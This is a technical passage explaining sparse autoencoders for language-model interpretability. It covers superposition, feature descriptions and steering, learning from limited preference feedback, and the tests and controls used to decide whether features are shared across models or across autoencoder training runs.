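# Sparse autoencoders for finding concepts shared across language models, and their use in alignment with little feedback

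## Sparse autoencoders, preference feedback and the argument that joins them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units drawn from many thousands. Researchers train SAEs because many of those units track something a person can name, such as a landmark, a language or a bug in a computer program. They hope that separately trained language models represent many of the same nameable things, so that what they learn about one model could be applied to another. They also hope that people's preferences about a model's behaviour depend on only a few such things, so that a developer could learn those preferences from a hundred human judgements instead of tens of thousands. If both are true, developers might be able to collect a few judgements on a small model and use them for alignment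 (getting a model to behave as people want) on a large one.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. Most SAE work takes activations from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a layer's output as the old vector plus one vector from attention, which moves information between tokens, and another from a small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately. The activation at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

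Examining a language model one neuron at a time works badly, because a neuron, a single unit that outputs one number, can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but when d is large it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can give each concept one of these. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, concepts interfere with one another, so when one is present, a reading along a neighbouring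 direction picks up a little of it too. This interference stays low as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at any one token.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours represented in two dimensions. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), each 120 degrees from the others. The first coordinate is a polysemantic neuron because it rises with red and falls with both green and blue, so its value alone cannot separate the three colours.

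Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that polysemantic neurons also appear when directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes. SAEs need only a weaker assumption than superposition, that an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list. Even this has known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues list concepts that models store in curved or multi-dimensional shapes.

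### How a sparse autoencoder works

The network has two layers. Write x for the activation, with d numbers in it. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

where E is a learned matrix with n rows, n being many times larger than d, and a and b are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is a direction in activation space. A unit of z together with its column is a feature, and all the features of one SAE make up its dictionary. (Some papers call a feature a latent.) Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

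‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activities in z, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild x from hundreds of features at once and fail to separate the concepts in it. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. Shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D to match would lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features, so designers usually fix each column's length at one.

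The penalty pulls every activity towards zero, including those of features that are plainly present. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with TopK, which keeps the k largest encoder outputs, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. Two common related methods are BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each feature.

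We can work through an example by hand, using the three colours as the dictionary. The columns of D are the three colour directions, the encoder uses the same directions, the offsets are zero, and we keep one feature (k = 1). The activation is x = (0.9, 0.3).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder output | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Green | (−1/2, √3/2) | −0.19 | 0 |
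| Blue | (−1/2, −√3/2) | −0.71 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0). The error is (0, 0.3), and its squared length is 0.09. The squared length of x is 0.90, so the single feature accounts for 90% of it. Explained variance is the corresponding figure for a whole dataset, measured around the mean activation.

The same example shows the shrinkage. With an L1 penalty at λ = 0.1, the best activity for red falls from 0.90 to 0.85, because the lower activity reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. The example also shows interference. One unit of red plus one of blue gives the activation (1/2, −√3/2). The encoder outputs 1/2 for each color, although a full unit of each is present, because the two directions partly cancel. Keeping only one of these two activities leaves 75% of the activation's squared length unexplained.

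Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered the neurons. But about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced dead features to 7% in a 16-million-feature SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4. But when they ran GPT-4 on the SAE's reconstructions in place of its real activations, it predicted text only about as well as a model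 trained with a tenth of the compute. The SAE therefore drops information that GPT-4 uses, and a preference that depends on that information will not show up in the features.

Good scores also do not prove that the features are real. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

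### Descriptions and steering

Training gives each feature a number but no description, and people cannot inspect millions of features, so language models write the descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used an early method, which showed GPT-4 five text fragments on which a feature fired strongly, with the strength marked at each token, and asked for an explanation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues showed a model 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, including some on which the feature fired less strongly, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features. To test a description, researchers give it to a scoring model along with new snippets, and the model has to pick out the ones on which the feature fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*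 (2026) makes the test harder by including snippets on which a different feature with a similar direction fires. It also has two models each write descriptions and check the other's.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that these scores depended more on the text corpus, the random draw of snippets, the explaining model and the wording of the description, taken together, than on the design of the SAE. On three of the four metrics, the overlap between the ten best-described features under one random draw and the ten best under another was at or barely above chance. This matters for comparing models because the most tempting way to match features is by their descriptions.

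Descriptions of this kind concern the text on which a feature fires. Steering tests what the feature does. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, spell out the procedure that Templeton and colleagues used: run the SAE, set aside the part of x it failed to rebuild, clamp the chosen feature to a new value α, decode, and add the leftover part back. Since the decoder is linear, this all boils down to

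x′ = x + (α − z_f) d_f

where z_f is the feature's current activity and d_f its direction. In the colour example, clamping red to 2 moves (0.9, 0.3) to (2, 0.3). The model then carries on from the edited activation with its weights untouched. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. When they clamped a feature for errors in code to a high value, it produced an error message for code that had no bug.

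Those cases were hand-picked. Earlier work had found that SAE features steered text poorly on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered text. Jørgensen and Hansen got results close to those of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, by choosing features using topic-tagged forum posts instead of automatic descriptions. Plain prompting still did better. A description can also be right about when a feature fires but wrong about its effect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that fires when the model says it is not a person. As they turned the feature up, the rate of these disclaimers fell from 87.5% to zero, although one would expect it to rise. Partway along, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent.

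### Learning from preferences

Developers mostly align models in another way, starting from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person has marked as better. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes these pairs as the data used by both main training methods. The judgement is quick to make but carries at most one bit of information. If the preferred response was shorter, more polite and correct, the label doesn't show which of these qualities mattered.

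A reward model is a network, trained on many such pairs, that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). The standard assumption is that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to write responses that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *REALM* (2026) notes that adding a reward model introduces its own noise and bias.

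Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It uses the language model itself to score responses, with r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. Substituting this score into the preference formula above gives a loss that can be minimised directly on the pairs. Minimising it makes preferred responses more probable, relative to the frozen copy, than rejected ones.

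Both methods adjust a very large number of weights using labels that each carry one bit of information, and standard preference datasets contain tens of thousands of labels. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) reports that the developers of PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, used over 40,000 manually annotated instructions. *P-Aligner* (2025) describes the data and computing requirements as a challenge for most developers.

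Some kinds of judgement will never get 40,000 labels. Only a few people can tell which of two answers about a drug interaction is the dangerous one, and their time is expensive. Minority groups have fewer people to ask, and the usual way of combining labels adds to the problem. *REALM* observes that most pipelines settle disagreements among annotators by majority vote and discard who said what, which erases a small group's view even when its members took part. Labels borrowed from a larger group can carry over that group's conventions. The PLLuM developers found that preferences for responses from mainly English-trained models brought English punctuation and style into the Polish. Labels for new risks are scarcer still, because when a model first shows an unforeseen behaviour, the only labelled examples are the ones somebody has just noticed. More labels would not always help. *RLHF May Not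 Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no real preference. A hundred considered judgements may be more useful than their number suggests, if a method can learn from so few. Below, "limited feedback" means roughly 10 to 500 judgements.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose a hundred judgements on a small model reveal that people dislike flattery, and that the small model has a feature for flattery. If a large model has a corresponding feature, the developer could turn that one down and collect no new labels. For this to work in general, five things have to be true:

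1. Different models represent many of the same concepts.
2. SAEs recover those concepts reproducibly.
3. Researchers can find which feature corresponds to which without human labels, and the correspondence survives a change of model size.
4. Preferences depend on few enough features that a few labels can identify them.
5. Acting on corresponding features has corresponding effects.

The whole scheme needs all five premises, but parts of it could work without the rest. Premise 4, with some way of acting on the features it picks out, would be enough to align a single model from few labels, even if no two models had anything in common. Premises 1 to 3 without premise 4 would give a useful map between models but would not reduce the number of labels needed. The scheme also has to do better than simpler methods that don't use features. Preference pairs are text, so a developer can take the hundred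 pairs from the small model and use them to run DPO on the large one, or to fit a linear classifier to the large model's raw activations (a dense probe).

If premise 1 is false, there is nothing to transfer between models. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the idea, that models converge on similar algorithms, from a strong form, that their internal representations converge as well. They find decent support for the weak form, but support for the strong form comes mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. The flattery scheme requires something in between. The two models can use entirely different coordinates as long as both have a feature for flattery, and whether they do depends heavily on the test used to decide that two features are the same.

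A failure of premise 2 would be harder to notice. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A feature with no match in another model might therefore reflect a real difference between the models or just chance in SAE training. If a developer had tied a preference to one feature, that feature could also be missing the next time somebody retrained the SAE.

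The savings in labels could disappear at premise 3 if people must label examples of flattery in the large model to find its flattery feature. The difference in size between the models is also a concern, because the aim is to go from small to large. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so one feature of a small model may correspond to several narrower ones in a large model, or to none. One response is to train a single dictionary on several models so that their features correspond from the start, which is the approach of *SharedSAE* (2026).

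To assess premise 4, suppose that a preference depends on exactly one feature in a dictionary of 65,536, with nothing known in advance about which one. Identifying it takes 16 bits, so at least 16 one-bit labels. The minimum rises to about 138 labels for ten features and to over 7,000 for a thousand, which is too many for limited feedback to supply. Real labels are noisy, which raises these numbers, but good descriptions could lower them by ruling out most of the dictionary beforehand, and so could accepting a rough answer. Researchers already look for such features. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) selects features that separate preferred from rejected responses, and *DSPA* (2026) steers SAE features as an alternative to weight-changing methods that it calls effective but expensive and opaque. Finding features that separate the two kinds of response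 is not yet evidence that a few features account for most of the preference.

Without premise 5, a developer could read the same concept in both models but be unable to control it in both. Barez and colleagues suggest three checks for a single feature: whether removing it removes the concept from the output, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it produces anything else. For premise 5 to hold, the results must match in both models. Early evidence that they may not comes from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, who also steered a disclaimer feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Increasing the feature in Qwen had brought out the philosopher, while decreasing it in Gemma made the model speak as a collective "we". The two features had similar descriptions, but no stricter test had paired them, so the result is not a clean counterexample, though it does suggest that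 a shared description is not enough to establish that two features match.

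## What it means for a concept to be shared between models

Suppose a small model A and a large model B each have their own SAE, and feature f in A and feature g in B both seem to fire on flattery. Whether f and g count as the same feature depends on the test. Researchers use at least six tests, and a pair of features can pass one and fail another, so a claim that two models share half their features means little unless we know which test was used.

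### Comparing two features

The most common test looks at activity. Run both models on the same text, write f(t) and g(t) for the two activities at token t, and compute the Pearson correlation

r = Σ (f(t) − f̄)(g(t) − ḡ) / √( Σ (f(t) − f̄)² × Σ (g(t) − ḡ)² )

where f̄ and ḡ are averages over all tokens. A value of 1 means that the two activities rise and fall in exact proportion. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, pair each feature of one SAE with the feature of the other that has the highest r. The sum runs over tokens, so they compare only models that cut text into the same tokens. *SharedSAE* gets around this by reading activations only where the tokens of all its models end at the same point in the text.

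Some researchers compare only which features fire, not how strongly. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), which uses a single SAE for several models, compares the 32 features active in one model with the 32 active in another. It divides the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one. This ratio, the Jaccard index, was about 0.6, which means roughly 24 of the 32 features were the same.

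A second test compares decoder directions by their cosine similarity,

cos(d_f, d_g) = d_f · d_g / (‖d_f‖ ‖d_g‖)

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) counts two features of the same model as a match when this is at least 0.7. The formula can't be applied directly to features from different models. Their activations may differ in length (2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B), and even models of equal width use unrelated coordinates. Researchers first need to learn a map between the models, called a stitch, by fitting x_B ≈ Wx_A + c to their activations on the same text. They can then compare Wd_f with d_g. The offset c drops out because a direction is a difference between two activations. If the stitch is poor, features that match well can appear not to.

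The third test is whether one description fits both features. A description amounts to a prediction of where a feature fires. If it is wrong for f on a fraction ε₁ of tokens and for g on a fraction ε₂, then f and g can disagree on at most ε₁ + ε₂ of tokens. This bound is weak when features are rare, as most are. For example, if f and g each fire on 0.1% of tokens and the description is wrong for each on 0.1% of tokens, it could cover half of f's tokens and half of g's while the two features never fire together.

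For acting on a model, what matters is the effect of an edit. Add α times the feature's direction to the activation and record how the log-probability of each possible next token w changes:

Δ_A(w) = log p_A(w | x + αd_f) − log p_A(w | x)

One can then repeat this in B with d_g and correlate Δ_A with Δ_B over the tokens both models have. The two values of α need to be chosen carefully, since a push that is mild in one model may produce gibberish in another.

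### Comparing many features at once

Two other methods, RSA and SVCCA, start from n pairs of features that have already been matched by another test, usually one that compares their activity. They test whether the features in A relate to one another as their partners in B do. For example, if flattery lies close to politeness and far from tax law in A, the same should hold in B. The n decoder directions from A form the rows of a matrix X, and their partners' directions form the rows of Y in the same order.

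Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between each pair of rows of X, does the same for Y, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Suppose the distances in A are 0.6 for flattery–politeness, 1.3 for flattery–tax law and 1.2 for politeness–tax law. The same distances in B are 0.7, 1.1 and 1.2. The ranks are 1, 3, 2 in A and 1, 2, 3 in B, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5.

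Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) takes more steps:

1. Centre the columns of X and factor it as USVᵀ. The columns of U are patterns across the n features, ordered by how much of the variation in X they carry. Keep the first k and drop the rest as noise. Treat Y the same way.
2. Find weights a and b that make the correlation between U_X a and U_Y b as high as possible.
3. Find further pairs of weights, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and average the correlations. These are the singular values of U_Xᵀ U_Y.

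Neither SVCCA nor RSA needs a stitch, because rotating all the directions of one model together changes neither score. If every distance in B is the same multiple of the distance in A, both scores are perfect, provided SVCCA uses the same k for both models. But a linear map that stretches some directions more than others can lower the RSA score while leaving the SVCCA score perfect. Lan and colleagues did find much lower scores with RSA than with SVCCA.

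The last test uses one model's code, meaning its list of feature activities, to rebuild the other model's activation. Simplified from *SharedSAE*, the formula is

x̂_B = D_B(s z_A) + b_B

where z_A is the code from A, D_B and b_B belong to B's decoder, unit i of z_A corresponds to column i of D_B, and s corrects for the different scales of the two models. The score is the explained variance of x̂_B. It covers the dictionary as a whole, and a rare feature contributes so little variance that the flattery pair could be entirely wrong without visibly lowering it.

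### Which tests imply which

For whole representations, some tests can be ranked by strength. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that if all the distances between texts match in two models, each text also has the same nearest neighbours in both, but that having the same neighbours does not guarantee matching distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) arranges such criteria in a lattice from strongest to weakest, and proposes describing what two models share by the set of criteria they meet.

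Tests on features are harder to order by strength, because passing one usually doesn't guarantee passing another. An exception is when every feature of A is exactly proportional to its partner in B. A's code, with each feature rescaled, then reconstructs B's activations as well as B's own code does. In practice, however, correlations between partner features are well below 1.

| Features can pass on | and fail on | because |
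|---|---|---|
| Activity | Direction | one SAE can mix part of a broad concept's direction into a narrower one |
| Activity | Effect | later layers may not use the feature |
| Activity | SVCCA | each pair can be fairly good while the overall arrangement differs |
| SVCCA | Activity | a symmetric arrangement looks the same with the wrong pairs |
| Description | Activity | one description can cover parts of two rare features |
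| Effect | Activity | different text can trigger the same behaviour |

The first row follows from an identity that Peng and colleagues discuss. Let m be the activity of a music feature with direction u, and j the activity of a jazz feature with direction v, where jazz never fires without music. For any λ ≥ 0,

m u + j v = (m + λj) u + j (v − λu)

Both sides describe the same activation with the same number of active features, and each feature fires on the same tokens. The jazz direction differs, and so does the strength of the music feature wherever jazz is present. If u and v are perpendicular and of equal length, and λ is 2, the cosine between the old and new jazz directions is 1/√5, about 0.45. Two SAEs could therefore have jazz features with a correlation of 1 that fail a test of direction similarity with a cosine threshold of 0.7.

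The second row matters more for alignment. Suppose f in A and g in B fire on the same tokens with proportional strength. In A, later layers use f to make the text more flattering. In B, the weights of the later layers map g's direction to almost nothing, and something else causes B's flattery. f and g match in activity and description, and g helps reconstruct B's activations. But turning g down doesn't make B less flattering, so premise 5 fails for this pair.

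Similar behaviour does not prove that features are similar either. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, cite two 2025 studies in which networks behaved alike but their internal representations did not align. For the SVCCA rows, Lan and colleagues report that pairs with a mean correlation of 0.6 can have a score of only 0.03. Conversely, in the three-colour dictionary from the previous section, SVCCA gives a perfect score to a pairing that gets all three colours wrong, because a 120-degree rotation takes red to green, green to blue and blue to red.

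### When one feature splits into five

A strict threshold can also miss a concept that both models have. Suppose flattery is present on 10% of tokens. A's SAE has one feature for it, while B's SAE has five, each firing on a separate 2% of tokens. B's features might represent praise for the user's writing, praise for their questions, and so on.

For features that are simply on or off, the Pearson correlation becomes

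φ = (P(both) − pq) / √( p(1 − p) q(1 − q) )

where p and q are the rates at which the two features fire. Here p = 0.10, q = 0.02, and both fire on 2% of tokens, because the narrow feature never fires without the broad one. The numerator is 0.02 − 0.002 = 0.018 and the denominator is √(0.09 × 0.0196) = 0.042, so φ is about 0.43. All five comparisons give the same figure. At a threshold of 0.7 the concept has no match in B, although a feature defined as "any of the five" would have a correlation of exactly 1. To pass on its own, a single narrow feature would have to cover more than half of the concept's tokens.

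Looser matching rules can still miss the concept. A rule that gives each feature only one partner leaves at least four of the five features unmatched. Lan and colleagues let several features choose the same partner, but they drop those cases from their main results because including them lowers the scores, and this would remove a split concept altogether. Comparing single features with groups of features solves the problem in principle. But a dictionary of 65,536 features contains about 10²² groups of five, and some will fit by chance, so the chosen group has to be checked on text that was not used to choose it.

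Splitting can come from the SAE's settings as well as from the model. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature for the prefix "a" caught 96% of cases beginning "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature caught only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature activated instead. In much larger dictionaries, a feature for the whole prefix came back. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could have as many features active at once as the largest ones, so too tight a limit may be the main cause. Anyone comparing a small model with a large one should therefore vary the size and sparsity of both SAEs before attributing a missing match to the models.

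### Weak universality, strong universality and true features

The terms weak and strong universality come from *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). Strong universality means that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits (the connections that compute with those features). Weak universality means that models share common principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The networks consistently used one general algorithm, which turns each element into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. But several families of matrices work for a given group, and the ones a network learned varied with its random starting point. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against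 strong universality.

For SAE features, a natural reading is that strong universality requires every feature to have a counterpart in the other model, while weak universality requires only that many do. This weak form is still stricter than the original, under which two networks could follow the same principle without sharing any features.

"True features" are the real components of activations, if there are any. Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, that the directions are distinct enough for the sum to determine its parts, and that the inputs thoroughly cover every combination. Under these assumptions, no other list of the same size can reproduce every activation using at most K directions at a time, and any shorter list must sometimes use at least 2K. They illustrate this with a person who always sees a tree beside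 a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, that person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", so the combined word would not have saved any words.

The theorem does not show that true features exist, and it applies to only one model at a time. Two models could have different true features, or they could share false ones. For example, if the training text nearly always mentions trees and sidewalks together, both SAEs may learn a merged feature, "sidewalktree", and the pair would pass every test above. This may not matter much to a developer, as long as the merged feature does the same thing in both models.

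### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence between models, though it does not use SAEs. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different goals and on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, text and images are shadows of the world that produced them. The paper suggests several pressures towards convergence. For example, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and a larger model is more likely to reach the best of them.

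Their main measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each of n items, find the k items closest to it in each model, and average the fraction in common:

(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If each item is a picture with its caption, a vision model and a language model can be compared without any map between them. On 1,024 such pairs from Wikipedia, language models that predicted text better had sets of neighbours more similar to those of vision models.

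Some critics object to the idea of convergence itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues define it, is not a representation, so representations could not converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what a representation is about, proponents of convergence may mistake chance correlations for shared content.

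Others challenge the measurements. Gröger and colleagues show that many similarity scores rise with a model's width even for unrelated representations, and that searching more layers for the best match raises them further. After they corrected for both effects, the correlation between language ability and one widely used global score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but that the convergence weakens under measures that require distances to match more closely.

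Koepke and colleagues also question the neighbour result. Among 1,024 items, ten neighbours are the closest 1%, and an item can be one of them just because the collection contains nothing closer. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in a language model may be a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They conclude that images and text share broad categories but not fine structure.

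This is a serious problem for the hypothesis but a much smaller one for transfer between language models. In the same enlarged collections, pairs of models that take the same kind of input still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models order captions within a single category of image, RSA scores ranged from 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. These results support premise 1, that different models represent many of the same concepts, but only indirectly, because the measures compare similarities between texts rather than features. Two models could have exactly the same features, but one might represent a text's language ten times more strongly than its topic, while the other did the reverse. The nearest neighbours of a French recipe would then be other French texts in the first model and other recipes in the second.

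### Controls

A similarity score needs a baseline, and the simplest is random pairing. Shuffling the pairs many times and recomputing the score each time shows how often random pairings score at least as high as the real ones. Gröger and colleagues use these shuffled scores to compute a corrected score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the observed score and τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. Chance scores can be far from zero for small sets of features. In one of Lan and colleagues' comparisons, shuffled SVCCA scores averaged 0.05 for 228 features and 0.15 for 24.

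The shuffle also has to repeat any search that produced the pairs. Suppose a feature fires once in a sample of 30,000 tokens, and the other SAE has 32,768 features that each fire once at random. About one of them will fire on the same token, giving a correlation of exactly 1. Lan and colleagues used these numbers of tokens and features for the small Pythia models. Their SVCCA baseline avoids part of the problem because they choose pairs by activity and score them on decoder directions, but a simple count of high correlations would not.

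Comparing against randomly paired features cannot show whether the similarity comes from the models or just from the text. Both models process the same text, so features that fire on a single common token will match even if the models learned nothing in training. To check for this, researchers train an SAE on a model with random weights and compare its features with those of the trained model. Lan and colleagues did this with Pythia-70m and found very little similarity, with only 1% of pairs remaining after filtering. However, they trained these SAEs on relatively little text, and only 2% to 4% of pairs remained when they used similar SAEs on ordinary models, so the contrast is weaker than it looks.

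A third control compares two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points, which gives a ceiling for the score. Any difference between them comes from SAE training. When Lan and colleagues did this for Pythia-70m, again with the lightly trained SAEs, SVCCA at matching layers averaged only 0.376. Suppose two different models score 0.30, shuffled pairs score 0.05, and two SAEs on one model score 0.38. Although 0.30 is low against a maximum of 1, it is (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.38 − 0.05), or about 76%, of the way from the shuffled score to the ceiling for SAEs of this quality.

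## Whether two autoencoders trained on one model find the same features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn quite different dictionaries, even when the runs differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. Premise 2, that SAEs recover concepts reproducibly, has to hold within one model before anyone can test it across two.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained every SAE on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. An SAE's features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired features across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions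 and once on the rows of the encoder matrix, which determine what each feature responds to. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

By this test, two SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their features. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the group behind the study, reported 53%. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the share was 30%. The cosines fell into two clusters, so most features had either a close partner or nothing similar. Adding more SAEs reduced the share of features without a partner only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no partner in the other eight.

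Some of the unpaired features were easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on fragments inside longer words. A researcher who had only the second SAE could easily have concluded that the model had no such concept.

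The overlap also fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features in common. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed. Researchers who match features between those SAEs may therefore find more agreement than they would with different seeds.

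### Stable and unstable features

An overall share does not tell a developer which features to trust. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, and changed only the starting weights. For feature i of one SAE, they estimated the probability that it reappears in another as

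p̂_i = (1/95) Σ_k 1[ max_j cos(d_i, d_j⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7 ]

where k runs over the other 95 SAEs, j runs over the features of each, and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. That may sound lax, but in GPT-2's 768 dimensions the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given one typically has a cosine of only about 0.14.

The mean was about 0.75, so a typical SAE had a match for about three quarters of the features in another. This is much higher than 42%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder, used a dictionary half the size and read a different part of a different model. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

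To test how much each kind contributes, they switched off either N stable features or 4N unstable ones, using more of the unstable ones because those fire less often and less strongly. They then measured how well the SAE still rebuilt the activations and how well GPT-2 predicted text when it ran on the rebuilt activations. Removing the unstable features did little harm, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did much more. Stable features therefore account for most of what the SAE captures of the model's function.

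Unstable features mostly respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones more often respond to phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively.

This is encouraging for a preference about flattery, which depends more on meaning than on spelling. But the masking test averages over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in rare situations would barely affect the result. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Some of the behaviours developers most want to catch are also rare.

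Stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many of the features still had high description scores.

### One plane, two sets of directions

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the instability to basis ambiguity, meaning that an SAE can represent the same region of activation space equally well with several different sets of directions. In the colour example from the first section, one SAE might learn red, green and blue, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane, while another learns yellow, cyan and magenta, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every point in the plane lies on or between two neighbouring directions of each set, so either SAE can reconstruct it from at most two features. For instance, the point (0.9, 0.3)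 is 1.07 red plus 0.35 green, or 1.07 yellow plus 0.73 magenta.

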